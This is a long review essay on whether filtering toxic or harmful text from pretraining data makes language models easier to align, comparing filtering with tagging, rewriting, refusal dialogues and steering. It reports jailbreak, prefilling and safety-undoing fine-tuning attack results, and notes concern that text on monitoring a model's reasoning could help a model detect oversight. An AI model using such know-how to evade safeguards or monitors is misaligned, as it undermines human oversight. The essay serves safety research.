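But a model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and a model that has seen little harmful text may be worse at that. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) even argue for adding toxic text, citing the finding that post-training does not remove toxicity. They want the model to represent toxicity more clearly so that developers can steer the model away from it.

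Two other results count against the premise. Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the pages with the lowest harm score. After the same safety training and maths problems, attacks succeeded against it 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for the model trained on everything. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI started out worse than the unfiltered model but chose fewer misaligned actions after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

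O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. This may be partly because compliance doesn't come from any particular kind of document. A model learns to follow instructions from recipes, manuals and homework answers, and can apply that skill to a harmful request if it has the knowledge to answer. If that is right, the premise could hold for dangerous knowledge but not for general willingness to help.

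### Four meanings of "easier"

People who say that filtering makes alignment easier could mean any of four things, each with its own measurement.

| Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|
| A less harmful base model | Toxicity or attack success rate before any post-training |
| Fewer examples | Number of safety examples needed to reach a chosen attack success rate |
| Durability | Attack success rate after further, harmless training |
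| Fewer over-refusals at equal safety | Over-refusal rates of models with the same attack success rate |

A filter could improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a base model might produce little abuse and still need many examples before it refuses reliably. An attack success rate measured just after post-training doesn't measure durability.

In its Gemma reports, Google clearly claims only that filtering should make the base model less harmful, and in *Gemma 2* it extends this claim to the fine-tuned model. It doesn't mention the number of examples in connection with filtering, or credit filtering with durability or fewer over-refusals.

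In its Gemini reports, Google lists filtering among its safety measures but does not claim that it makes post-training easier. Since Gemini 2.0, Google has also tested during pre-training how well the model can be steered towards different viewpoints and values, which it says does help with later alignment. A broad filter could make the model less steerable if it removed many of those viewpoints.

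### Llama 2's case for leaving toxic text in

Touvron and colleagues argued for the opposite policy. They did not filter the Llama 2 corpus beyond the cleaning Meta had already done, and they gave three reasons.

They wanted a base model that people could use for more tasks, including classifying hate speech. A model that has seen very little hate speech may be poor at recognising it.

They also wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups, a well-documented risk with C4's word list. They counted how often their corpus mentioned different groups. Among documents with gendered pronouns, for example, 51 per cent contained forms of "he" and 28 per cent forms of "she". The corpus was therefore unbalanced even without a toxicity filter. The team had no filtered version to compare it with, so the counts don't show how much worse a filter would have made the imbalance.

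Their third reason was that leaving the text in would let the finished assistant learn safe behaviour from fewer examples.

The team's measure rated only 0.2 per cent of documents as toxic, but it averaged the scores of each document's lines, which probably hid some of the abuse.

Touvron and colleagues tested the base models on ToxiGen and compared them with Llama 1 and two other open model families of the time, Falcon and MPT. The table shows the share of responses that an automatic classifier labeled toxic, with each model's size in billions of parameters (B).

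| Base model | Toxic responses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.3% (7B), 26.1% (13B), 21.2% (34B), 24.6% (70B) |
| Llama 1 | 23.0% (7B), 23.1% (13B), 22.6% (33B), 21.8% (65B) |
| Falcon | 14.5% (7B), 23.4% (40B) |
| MPT | 22.3% (7B), 22.6% (30B) |

The team speculates that Llama 2 did no better than the others because Meta hadn't filtered aggressively. The figures are only weak evidence of that. Two of the four Llama 2 models were less toxic than the Llama 1 model of similar size, and two were more toxic. The team says the larger corpus and different mix of sources could also explain the increases. Falcon's two models differ by nine points, which is more than most gaps between families. The scores do show that the prompt matters a lot, since more than a fifth of Llama 2's responses were toxic although only about one in 500 pre-training documents had scored as toxic.

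After post-training, toxic responses fell to between 0 and 0.02 per cent for all four Llama 2 models. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon had the least toxic base model in the table, but its instruction-tuned version still gave toxic responses 7.9 per cent of the time. This comparison isn't a fair test of filtering, however, because the developers used different post-training, and Meta had put a great deal of work into safety.

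The most important claim here is a single sentence by Touvron and colleagues, who write that models trained on less aggressively filtered text "required fewer examples to achieve reasonable safety-alignment". They don't say there which models they compared, how many examples each needed, or what they mean by "reasonable".

Llama 2's experiment on the amount of safety data compared six versions of the assistant that all started from the same unfiltered pre-training, so it can't show whether a filtered model would have needed more safety examples or fewer. All six versions were trained on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. Average safety scores rose with more safety data, and helpfulness scores stayed level. Over-refusal also increased. With all the safety data, it was still only about 0.05 per cent on ordinary requests,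 but it was much higher on 210 harmless requests written to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

The team also reports that the assistant quickly learned to write detailed safe answers, and that they stopped collecting written safety demonstrations after a few thousand. This suggests Llama 2 was easy to train in this respect, and a filtered model might have been just as easy.

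The three papers cited for the claim don't establish it either. Welbl and colleagues didn't put their filtered models through safety training, and Xu and colleagues didn't vary the pre-training corpus. Both papers support the worry about demographic erasure, but neither measures how many safety examples a filtered model needs. In the third paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues found that marking undesirable text during pre-training led to less toxicity than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning. This supports keeping harmful text with a label, but Meta kept it unlabelled. If anything, the result favours dealing with toxicity before post-training begins.

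Touvron and colleagues may have based their observation on unpublished experiments, and later work has made it more plausible. As published, though, it is a report of experience that outsiders can't check. Meta did filter Llama 3's corpus, but only by website, so it may not have abandoned the earlier view.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would begin with two corpora that differ only in their harmful text. Researchers would replace the text the filter removed so that both models trained on the same number of tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* did this by repeating documents it had kept. A third corpus, with the same amount of text removed at random and replaced in the same way, would show whether any effect came from losing harmful text or just from the repetition.

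The researchers would then train copies of each base model on different numbers of safety examples, from none to perhaps 30,000, and keep the rest of post-training the same. They shouldn't write the examples by probing only one of the models, because those examples would suit that model's weaknesses better than the other's. They would measure attack success and over-refusal in each copy, then fine-tune every copy on harmless data, such as maths problems, and measure both again.

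Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came fairly close to this design. They tested models with 1.7 billion parameters straight after pre-training, after safety training and after training on maths problems, and also measured over-refusal. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those compared. The others had also been trained on rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, and none had been trained on the raw corpus. The result suggests that filtering alone is worse than filtering plus such additions, but leaves open whether it is better than not filtering. Sam and colleagues also used only one amount of safety training, so they couldn't measure how many safety examples each model needed. Maini and colleagues included a model trained on the raw corpus, but they also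 used only one amount of safety training.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on maths problems.

| Safety examples | Unfiltered, before maths | Filtered, before maths | Unfiltered, after maths | Filtered, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 30% | 25% | 50% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% | 35% | 22% |
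| 30,000 | 6% | 10% | 28% | 18% |

In this example, filtering makes the base model less harmful, lowering its attack success rate from 60 per cent to 40. But the developer then needs 30,000 safety training examples to bring the rate down to 10 per cent, compared with 10,000 for the unfiltered model. Filtering does improve durability. When both models are trained on 10,000 examples, the filtered one starts out less safe than the unfiltered one but is safer after the maths problems.

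Suppose also that when both models have an attack success rate of 10 per cent, the unfiltered one refuses 4 per cent of harmless requests and the filtered one refuses 7 per cent. Filtering then increases over-refusal at equal safety. A company that runs its model only on its own servers might reasonably choose the unfiltered one, while a company that plans to release the parameters might choose the filtered one. Researchers would have concluded that filtering reduces attack success after post-training if they had tested only 1,000 safety examples, and the opposite if they had tested only 10,000.

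Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so training one model on each of the three corpora would take about 60,000. Much smaller versions of this experiment are feasible. Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 to 26 billion tokens, and each run took less than 200 chip-hours.

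## Experiments where toxic training text made models easier to detoxify

Llama 2's developers published no measurements to support their claim that lightly filtered models need fewer safety examples, but related measurements existed by then. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the corpus. In the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

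The table shows how each model differed from one trained on all of C4 without the dataset's usual word-list filter. The team fine-tuned each model to classify hateful and offensive text to test how well it recognised toxicity.

| Text removed from C4 | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Most toxic 2% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
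| Most toxic 5% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 24% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced the ability to recognise toxicity. The strictest filter hurt performance most. The model's score on one hate-speech test fell from 84.2 to 75.6, and the model did worse in all seven categories of question answering, including biomedical and academic questions.

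Longpre and colleagues accept that the models may have answered questions worse because they had less text to learn from. A quality filter that removed 54 per cent of C4 slightly improved question answering, so a smaller corpus isn't always worse, but the team didn't test removing the same amount of text at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes such a control, in much smaller models. Removing the 3.39 per cent of sentences that were toxic or hateful slightly harmed performance and clearly reduced bias. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally, without reducing bias as much. In that experiment, at least, the toxic sentences were no more useful for general ability than the harmless ones.

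Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pre-training to build the ability to recognise toxicity, and curb toxic output afterwards. They didn't test whether the more toxic models were easier to make safe, because they fine-tuned their models only for other tasks.

### Concepts that share a direction

Li and colleagues ran that test in 2025. They started from the finding that DPO suppresses toxicity without erasing it, and reasoned that suppression should work better in a model that represents toxicity clearly. They also had a theory of why filtering the training data might prevent a model from learning such a clear representation.

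While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving the state along that direction makes the concept more or less prominent. A model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so some directions must overlap. According to the hypothesis, a concept that rarely appears in training gets a direction that overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing that concept also suppresses the others.

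Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between vᵢ and vⱼ. Entanglement is 0 if a direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because two opposite directions are as hard to separate as two identical ones.

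For example, suppose a model has to fit three concepts into two dimensions. If it places them at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If it places them at 0, 80 and 100 degrees, the concept at 0 degrees has an entanglement of 0.17, while the other two have 0.94. Pushing the internal state ten units away from the concept at 0 degrees moves it 1.7 units along each of the other directions. Pushing it ten units away from the concept at 80 degrees moves it 9.4 units along the direction at 100 degrees. A developer who suppressed either of those two concepts would therefore largely suppress the other.

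The team tested the hypothesis on a tiny model whose internal state had four dimensions. The model learned from three artificial sources, each of which produced four distinct sequences, so it had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The highest entanglement score among those features must be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The researchers made one source rarer than the others, varied how rare it was, and trained the model ten times on each mix. Features from the common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare source were more entangled, but their scores fell towards that level as the source became more common.

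*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers some independent support from real language models. It finds that models are more likely to represent a factual relation, such as the one between France and Paris, as a simple direction when its terms often appear together in the training text. However, this is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than tone. The paper also doesn't measure how much the directions overlap.

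### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Every version's training data contained the same amount of C4 text, plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive posts. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, and the team trained two models with different random starting points for each proportion.

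Keeping the amount of C4 text constant avoids removing some of it to make room for 4chan posts, but the more toxic models also trained on more text. The team didn't train a model with the same number of harmless forum posts added, so some of the effect could come from the extra informal conversation. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored from 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text to 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent 4chan text.

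The researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny model. In Olmo-1B they used probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from part of a model's internal state. They trained one probe for each attention head, a component that carries information between words, on 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained on none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The average gain was small, but the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads are the useful ones for steering.

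In another test, the team listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained only on C4 and 11 for the model also trained on 4chan. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are not insults. The direction may partly reflect mere mentions of a group that 4chan users often abuse. Toxicity classifiers also mistake such mentions for toxicity.

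### Large gains from steering, small gains from fine-tuning

The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was to instruct them to be respectful and unbiased. Another was steering, which the team calls inference-time intervention. It shifts a model's internal state away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The team applied it at three strengths to the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

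The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data included 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxigen scores measure how toxic the model's continuations are on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher loss on ordinary web text means the treatment has damaged the model's language ability.

| Treatment | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
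| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Steering made the largest difference. Even weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the C4 model, and did much less damage to its language.

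Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.6, but it also raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a severe increase. After steering, the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had given before.

The losses also fit the entanglement hypothesis less well than the toxicity scores do. If 4chan text had made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts, the same steering should have raised the loss less in the 4chan model. Instead, strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the C4 model. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the same setting may have steered the two models by different amounts. The 4chan model's practical advantage is clearer than the reason for it, since at a similar loss of about 2.9 its toxicity score was 8.2, compared with 19.8 for the C4 model.

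Steering doesn't change a model's parameters, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without steering. They would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on C4 alone.

SFT and DPO do change the parameters, and most developers rely on methods like these. After SFT, the C4 and 4chan models differed by less than two points on Toxigen, which could easily be chance with two training runs per corpus. The SFT data was mostly general instructions, including help with computer code, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to examples written to teach safety. The DPO results are the best evidence that toxic text can help ordinary post-training. DPO lowered the C4 model's score by 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22, with almost no extra loss. On a second test, using sentence openings from the web, the scores after DPO were 29.7 for the C4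 model and 13.0 for the 4chan model.

Li and colleagues' results support a version of the Llama 2 paper's claim, namely that the same post-training achieves more after pre-training on a toxic corpus. But they didn't vary the number of SFT or DPO examples, so their results don't show how many fewer examples a developer would need.

They also attacked the models with a program that uses a model's own parameters to search for wording that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the C4 model and 82 per cent against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 per cent. The difference between the models under strong steering is 15 of the 200 requests, which could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more than the C4 model's, which may have made it worse at answering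 all requests, including harmful ones.

More toxic text wasn't always better. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 per cent 4chan text and then rose, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. After DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest, 26.9, at 15 per cent 4chan text and rose to 29.3 at 20 per cent. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment, and describe 25 per cent as deliberately excessive.

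### From a tenth of the corpus to a fraction of 1 per cent

Few developers are deciding whether to include as much toxic text as Li and colleagues tested. The smallest amount of 4chan text they added was 5 per cent, about 25 times the share of toxic documents in the Llama 2 corpus, which was about 0.2 per cent by the Llama 2 team's measure. A filter for only the worst material might remove less than that 0.2 per cent.

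About 0.6 per cent of their clean corpus, C4, was toxic according to Welbl and colleagues' scores, so the model trained on C4 alone had learned from roughly as much toxic text as an ordinary corpus contains. The experiment compares an ordinary corpus with one with added toxic text, but a developer choosing a safety filter has to compare an ordinary corpus with a cleaner one.

A rough calculation suggests that a light filter would have little effect. Adding 5 per cent of 4chan text lowered the Toxigen score after DPO from 38.9 to 33.9. If the benefit were proportional to the amount of toxic text, 0.2 per cent would lower the score by about 0.2 points, far too little to detect in an experiment of this size. But a model could learn most of what it needs from the first few million abusive posts, in which case removing the last traces of toxic text would matter more than the calculation suggests.

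Sam and colleagues note that most developers filter with simple rules against certain web addresses and explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of the harmful content. The experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests that light filtering has little effect. In a comparison of single training runs, removing the most toxic 2.3 per cent of C4 left the model's toxic output unchanged and reduced its ability to recognise toxicity by 0.7 per cent.

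The source of the toxic text matters as well as the amount. Abuse on 4chan is concentrated and has a recognisable style, so the model may learn a clear concept of toxicity more easily from it than from the wider web, where much of the abuse is scattered through comment sections, song lyrics and otherwise ordinary articles. The model learned more than the forum's slang, since what it learned carried over to Toxigen, whose statements about minorities are often hateful without being crude. However, the same number of mildly rude web pages might not have the same effect.

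### Later tests of whether harmful text helps

The later experiments described here examine related questions, but none repeats the comparison with a larger model or with realistic amounts of toxic text. In the closest one, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest pages was slightly easier to attack than one trained on everything, after both had been through safety training and training on maths problems. The team's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. However, their safest category excluded even mild swearing and casual references to alcohol, so the filtering also removed a great deal of harmless text.

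In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues retested versions of these models. The filtered models were not consistently better than the unfiltered ones at resisting fine-tuning meant to undo their safety training. They were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour. This is evidence that filtering failed to help, but it doesn't show that harmful text is beneficial.

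*Alignment Pretraining* found that extra documents about misbehaving AI led to better behaviour after post-training, and describes this as consistent with Li and Maini's findings. The researchers think their filtered model may not have learned why deception is harmful. They still see a use for filtering particular subjects, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching it.

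Other results favour learning less from toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and reduces their effect during training. Toxicity was up to 10 times lower than in models trained without the method, and up to 3 times lower than with alternatives such as DPO. These results show that a developer can reduce toxicity substantially without first making the model more toxic, but they don't show how a model trained this way would respond to later safety training.

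Evidence from image generators is mixed. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering unsafe pictures out of the pre-training data made the generators safer with almost no loss of image quality. But generators trained on data with no pictures labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe images, apparently by combining elements of safe pictures. Later fine-tuning also reduced the benefit of filtering.

Language models can combine harmless material into harmful output, which may be why filtering works differently for toxicity than for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad examples helps only with "propensities", such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise information. Models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that removing those documents can give robust protection.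 This is still a hypothesis, and it rests partly on comparing experiments that differ in other ways, since Maini's models had instruction training and theirs did not.

Rathi and Radford tested more directly whether filtering makes refusals harder to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. Some of these models had been pre-trained on text filtered for medical content. The model trained on text with individual medical tokens replaced by a blank marker refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Another model, which saw the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

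Removing whole medical documents worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. This result is more relevant to most developers, whose safety filters remove whole documents or websites, but it comes from medical text and a single model size.

Rathi and Radford argue that their success with filtering individual tokens doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary can refuse correctly by detecting unfamiliar words in a question. It can't recognise abuse that way, because nearly all the words also appear elsewhere in its training data. In support of this, they found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have trouble teaching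 a filtered model to refuse questions about one of those subjects while answering questions about the other.

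## Filtering compared with tagging, rewriting and adding safe text

A model may need to learn something about abuse to avoid it, but it doesn't have to learn this from raw abusive text. Suppose a forum post in the corpus explains how to secretly read a former partner's messages. Instead of removing the post, developers can tag it as harmful, rewrite it, or turn it into an example of a refusal. They can also add other text that shows good conduct.

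| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Some other document in place of the post |
| Tagging | The original post, with a marker that labels it as harmful |
| Rewriting | An article on how stalkers get into phones and what this does to their victims |
| Refusal dialogue | A conversation in which a user asks for the method and an assistant declines and explains why |
| Adding good conduct | The original post, plus new text in which someone faces a similar choice and behaves well |

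### Five ways to use a toxicity score

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of deletion and tagging. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. One experiment aimed to avoid toxic language, another to avoid revealing personal information, and a third to follow the standard style for Python code. Automatic programs, rather than people, scored every sentence or line of code. The team compared ordinary pre-training with five ways of using the scores.

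| Method | Use of the scores |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove documents with a poor average score and repeat the others to make up the length |
| Conditional training | Keep every sentence and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make the words of bad sentences less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give sentences with better scores more weight in training |
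| Advantage-weighted regression | Give more weight to sentences that score better than the model's own estimate |

Conditional training adds the tag to what the model has to predict:

P(tag and sentence | earlier text) = P(tag | earlier text) × P(sentence | tag, earlier text)

Training on tagged text teaches the model to recognise when harmful text is likely to follow and to write differently after each tag. The developer then starts the finished model's output with the "good" tag to get good text. In experiments, tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

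The average toxicity score of 4,096 generated texts was 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 with conditional training, almost 13 times lower. Filtering came first or second for all three aims, which were reducing toxicity, reducing personal information and improving Python style, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But for personal information and Python style, filtering reduced general ability the most, as measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger OpenAI model. That measure favours models trained in the ordinary way. On a test of writing working programs, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pre-training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training matched ordinary pre-training on the language tests.

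Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing the scores later, in ordinary models that had already completed 50 or 90 per cent of pre-training. For personal information, the fault score was 0.0013 with tagging from the beginning, 0.0018 with tagging from 50 per cent and 0.0023 with tagging from 90 per cent. Starting earlier also means tagging more text, so the differences could be due to timing, the amount of tagged text, or both.

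The same programs scored the training text and the models' output, which favours any method that trains on the scores. The models also had no ordinary safety training after pre-training, so the results cover only how harmful the base models are.

### Tagging at Nvidia and Google

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023) used plain sentences as tags in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They divided a corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4 per cent scored 0.5 or more, and the team added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." to the start of nine in ten of these. They added the opposite message to most passages that scored below 0.1. For the filtered models, they replaced the toxic passages with non-toxic ones, so all models trained on the same number of passages.

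The team then tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in the same way as Welbl and colleagues, generating 25 continuations of each opening. Filtering reduced the probability that at least one continuation was toxic by 17 per cent. Written tags reduced it by 61 per cent when the prompt began with a request for non-toxic text. Without that request, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, or about 7 per cent, which is less than filtering achieved.

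Tagging therefore works only if someone uses the tag. As with steering, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the tag out, or even ask for toxic text.

According to *Dolma*, Google reported using tags, also called control tokens, to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a predecessor of Gemini, but didn't give enough detail for others to reproduce the method. Korbak and colleagues add that tagging only a fraction of PaLM 2's pre-training data gave good results.

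In *Gemini 2.5*, Google lists "conditional pre-training" next to data filtering among its safety methods. It then explains filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not conditional pre-training. The name suggests tagging of the kind described here. Google doesn't disclose which text it tagged, how much, or whether the finished model's prompts contain a tag. Its safety results reflect all the methods together, so they don't show the effect of conditional pre-training alone.

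In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI describes only removing and redacting text in the corpus. It taught safe behaviour afterwards by training a second copy of the base model on safety data, then training the final model to imitate both that copy and a more capable one.

### Rewriting pages and teaching refusals

Maini and colleagues combined tagging, rewriting, refusals and moral lessons when they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, programming discussions and synthetic textbooks. Their classifier scored each page from 0 to 5, and they used the score to decide what to do with the page.

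Llama 3.1-8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3. It followed 12 prompts, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, with instructions to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption about the lynching postcard from Duluth becomes a conversation in which a mother explains to her child what lynching was. The child describes people hanging from trees, although the caption mentions no trees. The opening lines also leave out the year and the city. Rewriting can therefore lose facts and invent others, even when it makes the moral point clearer.

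The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines. The assistant was meant to avoid judging the user, explain what was wrong with the request, and suggest an alternative where one existed. The team replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "teacher" and "student", so that the lesson wouldn't depend on one format. It called these dialogues RefuseWeb, then had a model turn them into ordinary educational articles, called Moral Education.

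The team also inserted copies of a special tag at random positions in harmful text, adding 5 per cent to its length. Rates of 3 and 10 per cent worked less well. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model learned to predict it only near harmful material.

SafeBeam, the team's decoding method, uses that expectation while the model writes an answer. It keeps several partial answers and extends each by one token. For each extended answer, it computes the probability that the harm tag would come next, then discards the half with the highest tag probabilities. From the rest, it keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. If four candidates had tag probabilities of 2, 5, 30 and 60 per cent, SafeBeam would drop the last two, even if they were more fluent than the others.

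All the models then had nearly the same post-training, on a mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples. The tagged models also saw some tagged answers, to reinforce the tag's meaning. Before post-training, attacks succeeded 44 per cent of the time against the ordinary base model and 11 per cent against the one with the safety additions. After post-training and further training on harmless maths problems, the rates were 38.8 and 8.4 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 8.3 instead of 8.4).

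The team built up the pre-training data in steps, so the effect of filtering can be seen on its own. The attack success rates below were measured after the models were trained on the maths problems. The ability score is an average over nine standard tests, and the team didn't report it for every step.

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
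| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | not reported |

Filtering alone raised the attack success rate by 5 points, and each later addition lowered it: rewritten pages by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5, moral lessons by 5.1, and tags with SafeBeam by 11.6. The paper credits moral lessons with the largest gain, but they lowered the rate least. The team made the lessons from the refusals and added them afterwards, so the model may already have learned some of their content.

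The tags worked better when the team introduced them in pre-training than when it added them only in fine-tuning. After the models were trained on the maths problems, attacks succeeded about 8 per cent of the time with tags in pre-training and about 30 per cent with tags only in fine-tuning. This is one of the clearest signs that an early safety measure can be more durable than a late one, though the early version again used much more tagged text.

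The effect on over-refusal is less clear. The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but the results section, which covers 300 harmless requests that look harmful, reports no such loss and describes the safety-trained model as more helpful.

### Starting with safe text and adding the rest later

Maini and colleagues added rewritten pages and refusals from the start of pre-training. Sam and colleagues tested whether a later start would work better, using the same model size, data sources and budget of 600 billion tokens. Their models received the additions from the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens (120 billion), after 60 per cent, or never, and trained only on safe text until then. The model that never received the additions is the filtered model.

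With ordinary text generation, the base models that received the additions after 20 or 60 per cent of pre-training were the safest, and the filtered model was the least safe. Starting at 20 or 60 per cent still worked best after safety training, and starting at 20 per cent was the most robust after further training on harmless maths problems. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, probably because the method relies on the model having learned exactly what the tag means. Simple classifiers could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal states of models that had seen the tags from the beginning.

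The results differed under a stronger attack, in which a program searched for a string of characters that would make each model comply. The start time of the additions made no noticeable difference with ordinary generation. With SafeBeam, models that began the additions after 20 or 60 per cent of pre-training were much harder to attack than either the filtered model or the one that began them immediately.

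Earlier starts slightly improved compliance with ordinary harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they slightly increased over-refusal, although the answers the model did give were more often helpful.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models with an earlier start saw more safety text in total. They note that the models with the most safety text weren't always the safest, so quantity can't explain everything. That is a fair reply when comparing start times, but not for the filtered model, which had no safety text at all. They also measured variation by generating answers five times from each model, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they retrained the models.

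### Regular safety judgements in the text

*Beyond Safe Data* argues that even a perfectly safe corpus would not be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, the researchers built an artificial medical world in which some compounds, alone or in pairs, cause good outcomes such as lower blood pressure, and others cause bad ones such as heart failure. A sentence stating that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but one naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

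The team trained models with 135 million parameters on versions of this world, then attacked them in two ways. One was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The other was fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

| Treatment of the text | Prefilling attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful sentences | 30.6% | 43.2% |
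| Rewrite them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove all mention of bad outcomes | Near zero | Near zero |
| Remove the harmful sentences and add safety judgements | 7.6% | 2.2% |

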